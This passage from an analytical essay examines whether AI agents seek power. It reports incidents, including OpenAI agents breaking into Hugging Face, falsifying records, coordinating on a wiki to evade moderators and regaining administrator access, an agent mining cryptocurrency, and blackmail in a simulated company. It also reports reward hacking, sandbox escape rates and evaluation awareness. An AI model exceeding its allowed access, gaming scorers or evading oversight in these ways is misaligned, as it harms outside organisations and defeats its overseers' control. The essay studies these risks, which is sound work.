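| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Sol also classified around 60 of the agents as acting mainly to learn about the scorer, and roughly 30 as acting mainly to find solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels closely.

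The 66 agents with a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials are the most relevant to the threat model. But 97 agents were after the scorer, including at least 63 of these 66, so nearly all the agents interested in general access also had a specific use for Hugging Face in mind. The table can't show whether they would have sought general access without that use.

The reasons come from the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working out its next action. OpenAI tries not to train models on this text, so the models have had less pressure to make it look good, and these agents wrote about cheating in it quite openly. But a stated reason isn't always the cause of an action. An agent that sees hundreds of others attacking a company may join in because the others are doing it, then write down a reason that sounds sensible.

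Some of the agents' reasons were vague. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers hoped to find earlier agents' hidden logs. It added that the logs might contain something new even if all those agents had failed, and that it had a large budget left and could help the others.

### Impossible tasks and rewarded shortcuts

No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22% of them. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

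(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

This fits the earlier expected-value example, in which an agent that can't finish its task by permitted means has a reason to try anything with some chance of success. The agents rarely gave up, which made the problem worse, and OpenAI found that those it allowed to reason more were more likely to end up on the board.

Training had also rewarded some of the same habits. OpenAI reviewed old training runs and found an agent whose task was to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a weakness in the setup, copied the original and was rewarded. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the practice social media site it was using had no way to set the time. It gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. In one training run that contributed to the internal model,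 this kind of probing became more common as training went on.

The power-seeking theorems leave out how likely training is to produce each goal or habit, and these findings are direct evidence on that question. At least in this run, training seems to have made the dangerous habits more likely. But the evidence comes from OpenAI's review of its own records, and the company says only that the rewards may have contributed to what happened in July. The problem also appeared outside the internal model. Fortune (2026) reports that METR had found GPT-5.6 Sol trying to cheat so often that METR could not confidently measure the model's abilities.

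OpenAI believes the message boards had a similar origin. It trains models to share work through an official collaboration tool, and some learned to improvise a channel when they did not have the tool.

The agents' instructions allowed them to use only the intended weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. But many of them treated this rule as information about the scorer, and so as another obstacle to get around. A side-constraint works only if an agent treats it as a limit on what it may do, and these agents seem to have treated it as a condition for getting a good score.

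After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks outside infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions, so the behavior probably depended heavily on how OpenAI had set up the original test. But a hundredfold reduction would still have left about 7 of the 700 attackers, and a single agent found both the exposed credentials and the first way into Hugging Face.

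### How the case compares with the theory

The best evidence for instrumental convergence is the amount of general access the agents collected. Besides Hugging Face, they took over a customer's sandbox at Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a more convenient route to the internet. By July 13 they had also regained administrator rights over Artifactory, though the investigators aren't sure the agents used them. OpenAI describes agents that had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were pursuing access, information and credentials that might help the group.

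This is what we would expect from Thorstad's Goal Pursuit. The evidence is weaker for the thesis as a whole, which is about agents with very different final goals. The agents on the board were attacking different programs, but they were all trying to pass the same test, so it isn't surprising that they found the same things useful. The evidence would be stronger if agents with unrelated jobs, such as booking appointments and designing bridges, sought the same kinds of access.

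The behavior of a leading coordinator, which had sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, is evidence against an open-ended desire for control. It asked other agents to look for a link between Hugging Face's machines and the programs in ExploitGym. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, even though the group had just gained a great deal of access. An agent that valued control for its own sake would have had good reason to continue. But the coordinator's transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of budget or finished.

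Another agent planned to tamper with the grading of its own run, then made almost the same calculation as in the expected-value example. It estimated that tampering would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20% of spoiling the run. It therefore removed its preparations, having written nothing about the tampering being wrong.

The theory predicts these agents' behaviour less well when their survival is at stake. Omohundro's chess robot resists being turned off, but some of these agents agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs. One agent had a very large budget left when others urged it to stop early so that the group could learn how the scorer responded. It agreed, giving as its reason that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". It believed that the scorer would disqualify it because the correct flag already appeared in its transcript.

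An agent that expects to fail loses little by stopping, so this isn't irrational. But that doesn't explain why the agent would help the others. Many agents shared discoveries that were no use for their own tasks, and the investigators saw hardly any trading and no free-riding. Perhaps training to collaborate had taught them to treat other agents' success as part of the job. In that case the threat of shutdown would deter them less than it does in the calculations above, which assume that an agent cares only about its own task.

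### Restraint

The agents generally knew that they were outside their task. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked for this, no agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test. A few agents held back as a result. One decided that the activity was malicious and did not take part. Another had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose to do neither, though it kept using stolen credentials.

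An agent with access to someone's email account proposed writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and it asked the other agents for their consent. A second agent refused because this would be manipulating a person, and the first dropped the plan. The second agent had itself found the credentials used to start the attack on Hugging Face, so it was willing to help break into a company but not to manipulate a person.

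Such concerns rarely made much difference to what the agents did. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems until a third agent posted a "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent treated the message as authorization, although the sender had no authority to approve the action.

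No agent alerted a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. Several posted their concerns on the message board instead.

The agents also worked hard to falsify their own records. At least 96 transcripts contain false records of some actions, though all the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer and seldom wrote about hiding anything from people. But their methods would have worked on people too, because the investigators were reading the same records.

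### Reward hacking or a step towards takeover

Many commentators thought the press had exaggerated. *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, a late-July post by the blogger ndurner, argues that this was ordinary reward hacking, in which OpenAI had set the goal, supplied the tools and switched off the safeguards, and the models had done whatever earned the reward. The post borrows a distinction between "means-misaligned" models, which use forbidden means to pursue the goal they were given, and "ends-misaligned" models, which pursue a different goal. It places OpenAI's models in the first group. It also cites the researcher Herbie Bradley, who points out that reward hacking doesn't imply instrumental convergence.

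The computer scientist Cal Newport likewise saw no rogue agent. He noted that systems taking ExploitGym are supposed to break into computers, and he blamed OpenAI's sloppiness. Haldar's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, written after the two reports came out, calls the incident more a systems problem than an alignment problem. Haldar also agrees with the neuroscientist Anil Seth that phrases such as "sacrificed themselves" make the agents sound too human. The agents themselves used the word "sacrifice", but models learn to write from human text, so this is poor evidence that they felt anything.

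These critics are right that better engineering could have prevented the attack. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But the lack of such safeguards doesn't explain why the agents tried to break in.

The distinction between means and ends is also less reassuring than it sounds. Instrumental convergence is a thesis about means, so an agent whose only goal is a good score would fit the thesis if it took over a company's servers to get one. Bradley's narrower point is fair, because the thesis also predicts self-preservation and resistance to correction, and the July transcripts contain little of either. Some of the remaining agents waited when Hugging Face revoked their access, or reported to the board that a credential no longer worked.

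Cotra, speaking for herself and not for METR, takes a much darker view. She had expected to find a few agents stealing an answer key, but found more than a thousand cooperating on projects that outlasted individual runs. She wrote that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She fears that another jump of this size could lead agents to set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company and eventually take control from there.

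The comparison with earlier cases is fair, since those mostly involved single agents editing tests or finding answer files. "Halfway" is harder to assess, because nobody has a scale for it. The agents were far along in numbers, coordination and skill, but much less so in wanting lasting control. Cotra observes that they weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, but argues that they easily could have been if they had been concerned with human investigators instead of a scorer. That claim about ability is plausible, but it leaves open what would make agents care about human investigators.

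OpenAI's position draws on both views. Its technical report describes an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. Its public summary calls the incident a "warning shot". The company responded by slowing its most advanced development while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

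The outside investigation could not settle the dispute because its agreed scope left out the most relevant questions. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how training had produced the behavior, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or look for victims unconnected with the attack on Hugging Face.

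The period the outside investigators examined ended on July 13, but the agents' activity continued. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to become administrators again. They then gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters and obtained credentials for the service that stores the company's secrets. Their activity set off an alert that led OpenAI to begin stopping the test runs the same day. OpenAI does not describe the agents' actions as resistance to being removed, but the episode shows that access can outlast the agents that first gained it. OpenAI reports that in an earlier attack on its own systems, the agent was trying to complete its assigned task. It gives no reason for the agents' actions on July 19, and the outside investigators never saw the transcripts of those actions.

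## How often AI systems take more access than a task allows

The attack on Hugging Face can't show how often agents take access nobody gave them, or how many of them do it to gain influence. Researchers can count how many agents take extra access by giving them all the same chance to do so in a controlled test. Interpreting the count is harder, because agents with different tendencies can do the same thing.

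### One act, several explanations

Suppose the billing agent uses the forgotten password to open the customer database. It may tend to gather access wherever it can, which would be a small instance of the motive in the threat model. It may instead be over-persistent, trying to finish a job when it should stop and ask. It may have misread its instructions and assumed it was allowed to use everything in the repository. Or, if this is a test, it may be playing a role because the scenario resembles a story about a rogue AI.

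Testers can tell these explanations apart by changing the circumstances. An over-persistent agent should leave the password alone when the task is easy, and it has no use for the database once the program runs in under an hour. An agent that seeks access because access is generally useful has some reason to take the password even during an easy task, and to keep a copy for later. A plain rule against using stray passwords should stop an agent that had only misread its instructions. If the behavior disappears when testers rewrite a dramatic scenario as a dull one but keep the same access available, the agent was probably playing a role.

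Taking unneeded access and keeping it is much better evidence of power-seeking than taking a shortcut to finish a task, but it isn't conclusive. An agent might keep a password only because nobody asked it to delete its notes, and an agent that wanted power might leave the password alone if it expected to be caught.

### A sandbox with a way out

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Siren, which Anthropic now uses to test new Claude models. Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something that would help outside it, such as a credential, a file or a simulated internet service. Siren has 26 kinds of sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. No scenario gives the model permission to leave, but many add some temptation, such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. According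 to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a second, properly secured sandbox surrounds the weak one so that an escape can't harm real systems.

Siren measures whether a model reaches outside, whether it uses what it finds, and whether that use is "misaligned", meaning that no reasonable reading of the task allowed it. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports that Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but misaligned use occurred in only 0.6% to 1.6%. So when these models reached outside, misaligned use followed less than a tenth of the time. The rate of misaligned use was 25.8% for the older Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1.

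Anthropic also ran a separate test with more than 1,800 scenarios, which counted how often a model used material from outside the sandbox.

| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside material |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the Mythos 5.2 system card, the safety report Anthropic published with the model, has a separate section on sandbox escapes.

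In the Siren results, the wording of the instructions affected how often models reached outside the sandbox much more than deadlines and cost warnings did. Removing the deadlines and warnings changed the rate by at most 6 percentage points. In some scenarios, the instructions put the model in general charge of the computer, or asked it to search thoroughly and report where it had looked. Removing such text lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. When Anthropic named the type of sandbox and added six plain rules, including one telling the model to stop and say so if it lacked something it needed, the rate fell by 68% to 96% in every model.

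This pattern is better explained by models misreading what they were permitted to do than by a wish for power. An employee told that a machine is entirely theirs to manage might also use access that nobody mentioned. A tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox also lowered the rate by 7 to 33 points, so some models had probably gone outside because they saw no alternative except giving up. When Anthropic combined the rules and the reporting tool with a program that checks each action before it runs, models reached outside in 0% to 3.7% of scenarios.

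A model that wanted more access could also obey a plain rule because it expected enforcement, so these results don't rule out a desire for power. Siren also leaves part of the threat model untested, because its bait always helps with the task. It can't show whether a model would take access that was useless for the task.

### Benchmarks of instrumental goals

Azarm and Wei (2026) come closer to testing that in *SysAdmin*. They put language models in charge of a realistic Linux computer in a sandbox and counted behavior as power-seeking only if it went beyond what the task required. They looked for self-preservation, growing autonomy, resource gathering, changes to the environment and concealment. A language model judged the results, and the researchers used human-labeled examples to correct for its bias. The corrected rates of power-seeking ranged from 0% to about 5% across the tested models.

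A low rate could simply mean that the judge misses cases. To check this, Azarm and Wei ran the test with prompts that explicitly told the models to seek power, and the judge detected the power-seeking every time. This check is useful but limited, because a model following such a prompt has no reason to be subtle. The judge might still miss an agent that gathered a little extra access for a plausible-sounding reason.

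Azarm and Wei found less power-seeking than either specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the wording of a task but not its purpose, or resistance to changes in the model's goals. They list this resistance separately, but it is one of the tendencies Omohundro predicted, so someone testing his version of instrumental convergence would count it as supporting evidence and get a higher total from the same experiment.

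The philosopher Leonard Dung, who defends a version of the power-seeking argument, helped build another benchmark, *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026). It gave agents realistic jobs in which breaking an instruction could be useful for certain goals. The researchers kept the stakes low so that the agents would be less likely to suspect a test or act out a story. After adjustment, they counted instrumental behavior in 86 of 1,680 samples, or 5.1%.

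Their design suits the measurement problem well because its eight versions vary conditions such as how clear the instruction is, whether the agent has permission, how useful the violation would be, and whether an honest route to the goal is blocked. Over-persistence is a good explanation if violations occur mainly when the honest route is blocked, but a poor one if they continue when the violation isn't useful. The overall 5.1% is weak evidence of how often violations happen in everyday work, because the test is built around blocked routes and useful violations, which may be much rarer outside it.

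Some benchmarks score only a model's written answers. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) studies OLMo-3, an open language model, at different stages of training. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training on tasks whose answers a program can check. In one prompt, the model plays an AI system that is organizing a climate change conference and whose main goal is to achieve as much as possible for the climate. The model has to explain how it would handle a situation, and another language model scores the answer between 0 and 1 for signs of instrumental convergence. Because the prompt assigns the model a role, role-play is hard to rule out, and a high score may show only that the model knows what an ambitious AI would plausibly write.

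### Blackmail in a simulated company

Role-play is also the main difficulty with the best-known experiment of this kind, Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment". The study placed models in a simulated company and gave them reasons to act against the company. Claude Opus 4 engaged in blackmail and other insider misconduct in up to 96% of tested scenarios, according to The Jerusalem Post. It was most likely to do so when it faced replacement or when its assigned goals conflicted. In one run, after reading emails suggesting that it would be shut down, the model threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

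The blackmail resembles the resistance to shutdown that Omohundro predicted for his chess robot. But the scenario supplied both the threat of shutdown and the secret, and a model trained on a great deal of fiction can easily predict what happens next. The 96% rate therefore applies to a situation designed to produce blackmail, which few office assistants will ever encounter.

Anthropic now believes that the behavior came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and it reports that newer models no longer behave this way, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If Anthropic is right about the cause, the study is weaker evidence for instrumental convergence, because the model may have imitated a familiar character without working out that survival would help with its task. The harm to the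 person being blackmailed would be much the same, and an agent that imitates a power-hungry AI could also go on to seek power for as long as the situation kept suggesting that role.

A 2026 follow-up on the Anthropic alignment blog looks for more concrete failures. Its cases include agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabeled a transcript or coached a person acting on their behalf. Some of these agents acted on motives the user had not given them, such as protecting another model. Developers can check ordinary work for these acts much more easily than for a plot about a secret affair. But the acts mostly interfere with oversight, and none is an attempt to control infrastructure.

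### Break-ins during security tests

Real incidents avoid the problem of artificial plots, though many began as tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises, all built by the same partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet.

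An honest mistake explains only part of this behavior. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still attacked. In all four incidents, though, the models kept working on the exercise, sometimes tried to stop the task, and never tried to conceal evidence, which looks like over-persistence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) similarly attributes the behavior to "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning here could include concluding that a real server must be part of the simulation because the exercise would otherwise have to end.

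In another case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately left internet access on when it asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations.

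### The Medicare portal and the German wiki

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent also gained access to non-public files outside a hacking exercise. It was working on a health research task, and the files were on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the incident in September and said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

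The research task explains the agent's interest, since unpublished statistics are useful for studying health care. Reading files on a statistics portal also falls far short of controlling Medicare. The case is good evidence of redirection but adds little evidence about motive, much like the table of reasons the Hugging Face attackers gave for joining.

The wiki case has more to do with how agents behave when people try to stop them. The agents' task required them to look things up on the internet, and OpenAI meant them only to read web pages. They found a way to write to DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers that anyone can edit. According to the researchers quoted by Import AI (2026), the agents used it mainly to get through their task, by asking for answers, pooling results and sharing ways around their restrictions. This was repurposing, much like other OpenAI agents' use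 of a package repository to leave notes.

Fortune (2026) reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits over about two months. According to the Ars Technica article *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, they used 3,700 names, though one agent may have used several. When the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, an agent posted a workaround on a backup page, and agents tried to hide from the people limiting their messages.

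Of the cases so far, this one comes closest to AI agents keeping control against an owner's wishes. But the agents still had tasks to finish and a use for the message board, so their persistence doesn't show that they would have kept the board once they had no use for it. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki* (2026) also notes that the researchers who found the posts had no access to the agents' chains of thought. They could read what the agents told each other, but those messages may not fully explain the agents' behavior. The agents also didn't hold out against OpenAI for long. Their activity fell sharply a day after the company found out.

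### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

An older case fits over-persistence less well. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an agent model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and signs of cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money. The researchers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder.

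The alerts recurred at irregular intervals across several runs. The researchers compared the times of the alerts with the training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. They saw in the logs that the agent itself had started the steps that led to the traffic. It had used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. In one instance, it had also opened a connection to an outside address, of a kind that can bypass the firewall and let someone control a machine remotely.

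None of the task prompts had asked the agent to mine cryptocurrency, and the tasks didn't require it. An agent that is only trying too hard to finish a programming job has no reason to do this. But money is a standard example of something that helps with almost any goal, and *Let It Flow* calls the behavior "instrumental side effects" of training.

The word "instrumental" may be too strong, because the researchers identify no goal that the money would have served and no plan for spending it. Reinforcement learning also makes an agent try many actions, some of which may come from text and code it has seen before. Mining software is common on misused servers, so the agent could have started it by imitation, with no use for the proceeds. Power-seeking would be a much better explanation if there were evidence that the agent had tried to save the money or spend it on more computing time. The researchers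 also give no rate for such behavior, so its frequency is unknown even within ROME's own training.

### Missing denominators

Calculating a rate requires the number of cases and the number of occasions on which one could have occurred. For most real events, only the number of cases is public, and it is unreliable because companies choose what to disclose and outsiders usually learn of the rest by luck or persistence. Reuters reports that researchers found the German wiki in late August 2026 by searching the internet for signs of unauthorized agent activity. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), they later added ten more websites to their report, but most of these had only a handful of posts, and nobody had traced most of them to a company.

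The number of reports may be growing because people are looking harder, rather than because agents are misbehaving more often. For example, after three break-ins came to light, Anthropic found a fourth, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

Anthropic is unusual in publishing denominators for these break-ins, and the rate depends heavily on which denominator is used. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same three, the fourth, and nothing else as serious, a rate of one in 120 million. But in most of those transcripts, the model may have had no connection to the outside world and so no opportunity to break into anything. In AISI's test, where internet access was on and the task was to hack, the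 rate was 9 in 43, or about one in five. All these figures are correct, but they measure different things, and none of them is the chance that an agent on an ordinary office task will misuse a password.

For ordinary use, the closest figure comes from Anthropic's monitoring, published in a report that also covers Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found the actions in question in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and they were aimed at finishing the user's task, not at any independent goal. A completion is a single response from the model, and a long task can take hundreds. If a task takes 200 completions, and each flagged one falls in a different task, then up to

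200 × 0.0001 = 0.02,

or 2% of tasks, could contain a flagged action. The monitoring can also count only what it detects.

### Models that suspect a test

Controlled tests have a known number of runs, so rates can be calculated, but a model may behave differently if it realizes it is being tested. UK AISI describes an agent that worked out from its surroundings, and from what it knew of the institute's work, that it was in a sandbox for evaluations. Newer models seem to do this more. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure based on models' internal activity. By this measure, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test, and let this influence a real choice, in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how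 the suspicion changes the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

A rough calculation shows how much suspicion could matter for the sandbox results. Suppose a model never uses outside material when it suspects a test, and suppose Mythos 5.2 suspects one in 43% of sandbox scenarios, as in the audits. Its rate of 3.1% would then come entirely from the other 57%, where it would be

0.031 / 0.57 ≈ 0.054, or 5.4%.

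That is still far below the 39% for Mythos 5. For suspicion to explain the whole difference, Mythos 5.2 would have to suspect a test in about 92% of scenarios, even if Mythos 5 never did. Such a high rate is conceivable, because a weak sandbox with a useful credential just outside it looks a lot like bait, but it is much higher than the audits found.

### Whether the rates are falling

Newer Claude models exceed the access a task allows less often than earlier ones. Mythos 5.2 used outside material about a thirteenth as often as Mythos 5, and misaligned use in Siren fell from 25.8% to 12.7% and then to below 2%. The models faced the same scenarios, so an easier test can't explain the drop. But the comparison covers only one company's models, and there is no similar series for the agents behind the Hugging Face attack or the German wiki.

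Anthropic isn't sure why its models improved. According to 杨, its researchers think that examples of good behavior and training tasks that teach models to respect boundaries may have helped. If they did, that would be encouraging, because the power-seeking theorems don't establish which goals and habits training makes likely, and here training seems to have made a dangerous habit rarer. It would also give some support to Thorstad's view that agents can value other things enough not to seek power.

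It's less clear how far the improvement extends. The models may have learned to respect limits in general, or they may have learned to behave well only in sandboxes like those used in training. Either could explain a low score in Siren, but a model that respects limits in general would be more likely to respect a kind of boundary it has never seen. The newest models still reached outside the sandbox in at least a fifth of Siren's scenarios, so they haven't learned to stay inside consistently. Siren's tasks are also routine, while the tasks that led OpenAI's agents to their message board were impossible. An agent that is only modestly inclined to respect limits may do so when it would gain little by crossing them, but not when it would gain a lot.

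The number of cases can also stay constant or grow while the rate falls. If a model misuses access a thirteenth as often but people give agents thirteen times as many tasks, the total stays the same. The more useful trend for the threat model would be how often agents take access their tasks don't need and keep it after finishing. Siren's scores don't measure that, so even scores of zero wouldn't settle the question of motive.

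## What counts as controlling infrastructure

An agent that wanted to take over a water system would also need the ability to run it. That ability is hard to judge from news reports, because a headline about hackers in a water company can mean that they read some office email or that they shut off a town's supply. It helps to sort such cases into four levels of increasing control.

| Rung | What the intruder can do | Example at a water company |
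|---|---|---|
| Access | Enter a system | Read the maintenance schedule on an office computer |
| Ability to disrupt | Stop the system or make it fail | Switch off the pumps |
| Operational control | Make the system do what the intruder wants | Keep the water flowing and choose which districts get it |
| Lasting control | Go on doing so when the owners try to stop it | Still choose after the company has changed its passwords and sent crews to the pumping stations |

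Operational control here means being able to direct a system's normal work, such as delivering water or electricity, and not only to stop it. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning, which could include causing a blackout on purpose. Under that broader meaning, disruption and operational control would be the same thing for anyone whose aim is destruction. Most of what an agent could want from infrastructure depends on its normal work continuing. An agent that schedules a factory's production, for example, gains nothing from an outage.

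Anyone making a claim about control also has to specify which part of the system is controlled and for how long. An intruder can have operational control of one pump for ten minutes but only access to the rest of the network. It is also possible to reach a higher level without passing through the lower ones. For example, a crew that digs through a cable disrupts a telephone network without entering any of its computers.

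### The computers that run machines

Operational technology (OT) means the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. At a town's water tank, for example, a sensor measures the water level. A programmable logic controller, which is a small, rugged computer, reads the sensor and starts a pump when the level falls below two meters. Supervisory software collects readings from many such controllers and shows them on a screen, where an operator can override any of the controllers. Other programs store years of readings so that engineers can plan repairs. The office network, where staff send bills and answer email, is information technology (IT).

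Engineers often describe this arrangement with the Purdue Model, which numbers the levels from 0, for sensors and motors, up to 4 and 5, for business networks. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (December 2025), guidance from CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies in five other countries, uses the Purdue Model to show where companies put AI. Companies typically use predictive models at levels 0 to 3, where a model might warn that a generator is about to fail. They typically use language models at the business levels, sometimes with data exported from the OT network.

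A billing agent at a water company would therefore start at the top of the model, several levels above the pumps. Each level can have its own passwords and kinds of equipment. But the levels are rarely sealed off from each other, because managers want to see production figures and engineers want to check a machine from home. Each link that serves these needs is also a possible route to the lower levels.

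### Why each rung is harder to reach

An intruder inside a control network may see little more than device names and numbers. Setting 40 might be a temperature or the position of a valve. Two treatment plants with the same owner can have different pumps, pipes and controllers, so knowledge of one may be useless or misleading at the other. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), an article on research by the security company Kaspersky, treats this kind of knowledge as the main barrier to physical damage. Kaspersky thinks the barrier may not last, because industrial firms now describe their operational technology (OT) problems to public AI models, and it expects attackers to use the knowledge that builds up there. Experts interviewed in Alspach's *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (2026) also think AI is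 making specialized equipment much easier to target.

An intruder's ignorance of a system is more likely to prevent operational control than disruption, because a clumsy intruder can break things by accident. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, points out that industrial equipment can be sensitive to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack could interrupt an essential service. An experiment by the security company Forescout also caused damage. Its researchers used Claude to adapt an attack on one model of industrial controller to work on another, and the work ended with the controller permanently disabled, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*. That result might have satisfied a saboteur, but it would have prevented an attacker from using the controller.

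An attempt to control a plant can also end with its safety devices shutting it down. A relief valve on a boiler opens when the steam pressure overcomes a spring, regardless of the control software's commands. Many plants add a separate safety controller that shuts a process down when a reading leaves its safe range. These devices prevent the worst damage, but a plant that has shut down delivers nothing, so someone who only wants an outage can still cause one. The devices also don't block harmful commands that keep readings within the safe range, such as running a pump at normal speed but sending the water to the wrong district.

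Running a system is harder still, because conditions keep changing. Electricity supply on a grid has to match demand from second to second. Operators adjust power stations, plan around repairs and telephone their colleagues in neighboring regions. An agent that took over the whole job would have to do all this well enough to avoid a collapse. Leaving the staff and their software in place and changing a few of their decisions would be much easier. The factory's agent, for instance, could achieve most of its goal if the local substation always cut off other customers first during a shortage. An agent could have that much operational control without knowing how to run a grid, and the operators might take a long time to notice.

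Once the owners do notice, they have an advantage that they would not have in a cloud account, because they can go to the machine. Suppose the town's tank holds 2,000 cubic meters of water and the town uses 250 cubic meters an hour. If an agent stops the pumps while the tank is full, the town has

2,000 / 250 = 8 hours

before the taps run dry. In that time a crew can drive to the pumping station and turn a switch on the wall from "remote" to "hand", after which the pump ignores commands from the network. A grid stores much less, so customers lose power at once, but crews can restore it in a similar way.

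To have lasting control, an agent would also need to keep the equipment working. Pumps wear out, and a treatment plant that runs out of chlorine can't make water safe to drink. The agent would need people to deliver chlorine and replace pump bearings, whether or not they knew they were working for it.

But staff can't take back control that they don't know they have lost. SANS, which trains security specialists, describes defenders who concentrated on protecting the controllers and overlooked the systems that operators use to see and manage a process. When operators lose that view, the plant suffers even if every controller is intact. Concealment helped the Stuxnet operation against Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, which came to light in 2010. Centrifuges there failed without apparent cause, according to *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a report from CSET, a research center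 at Georgetown University. Stuxnet's makers could keep disrupting the plant as long as the staff looked for faults in the machines. Such disruption can do damage for as long as lasting control can, but it doesn't meet the definition above, because the owners weren't yet trying to remove an intruder.

### The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid

On December 23, 2015, intruders cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine by working the controls of three regional distribution companies. They had spent months in the companies' office networks learning how the staff operated the grid. At one company, operators watched the intruders move the pointer across a screen and open circuit breakers, but could not stop them.

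A US government team later interviewed staff at the companies and estimated that about 225,000 customers had lost power. The intruders had also damaged equipment that let staff operate substations remotely, so crews drove out and closed the breakers by hand. They restored power within about six hours. Two months later, the companies were still running their networks under constraints because they had not replaced everything they had lost.

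The intruders had access for months and clearly had the ability to disrupt. They also had some operational control, since they could choose which breakers to open and used the same controls as the operators. But they only switched things off, and nothing in the attack shows that they could have kept the grid supplying customers of their choice. They did not have lasting control, because people with keys and vehicles undid most of their work the same day, despite their attempts to slow the recovery. The attack therefore belongs on the second rung, though it briefly and partly reached the third.

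The intruders may have wanted only a blackout, in which case the attack doesn't show what they were capable of. But the crews operated the breakers by hand and didn't have to outwit the intruders at their computers, so a more skillful intruder would have faced the same crews and breakers.

But such an intruder could have given the crews more substations to restore. Suppose a company has ten crews and each needs an hour per substation, including the drive. They can restore 30 substations in three hours, but 300 would take them 30 hours, and by then hospitals may be running out of fuel for their generators. An attack on many sites at once can therefore exceed what the crews can handle, even if no single site is harder to restore. The Ukrainian crews also still knew how to run their system by hand, and a more automated grid may employ fewer people who can.

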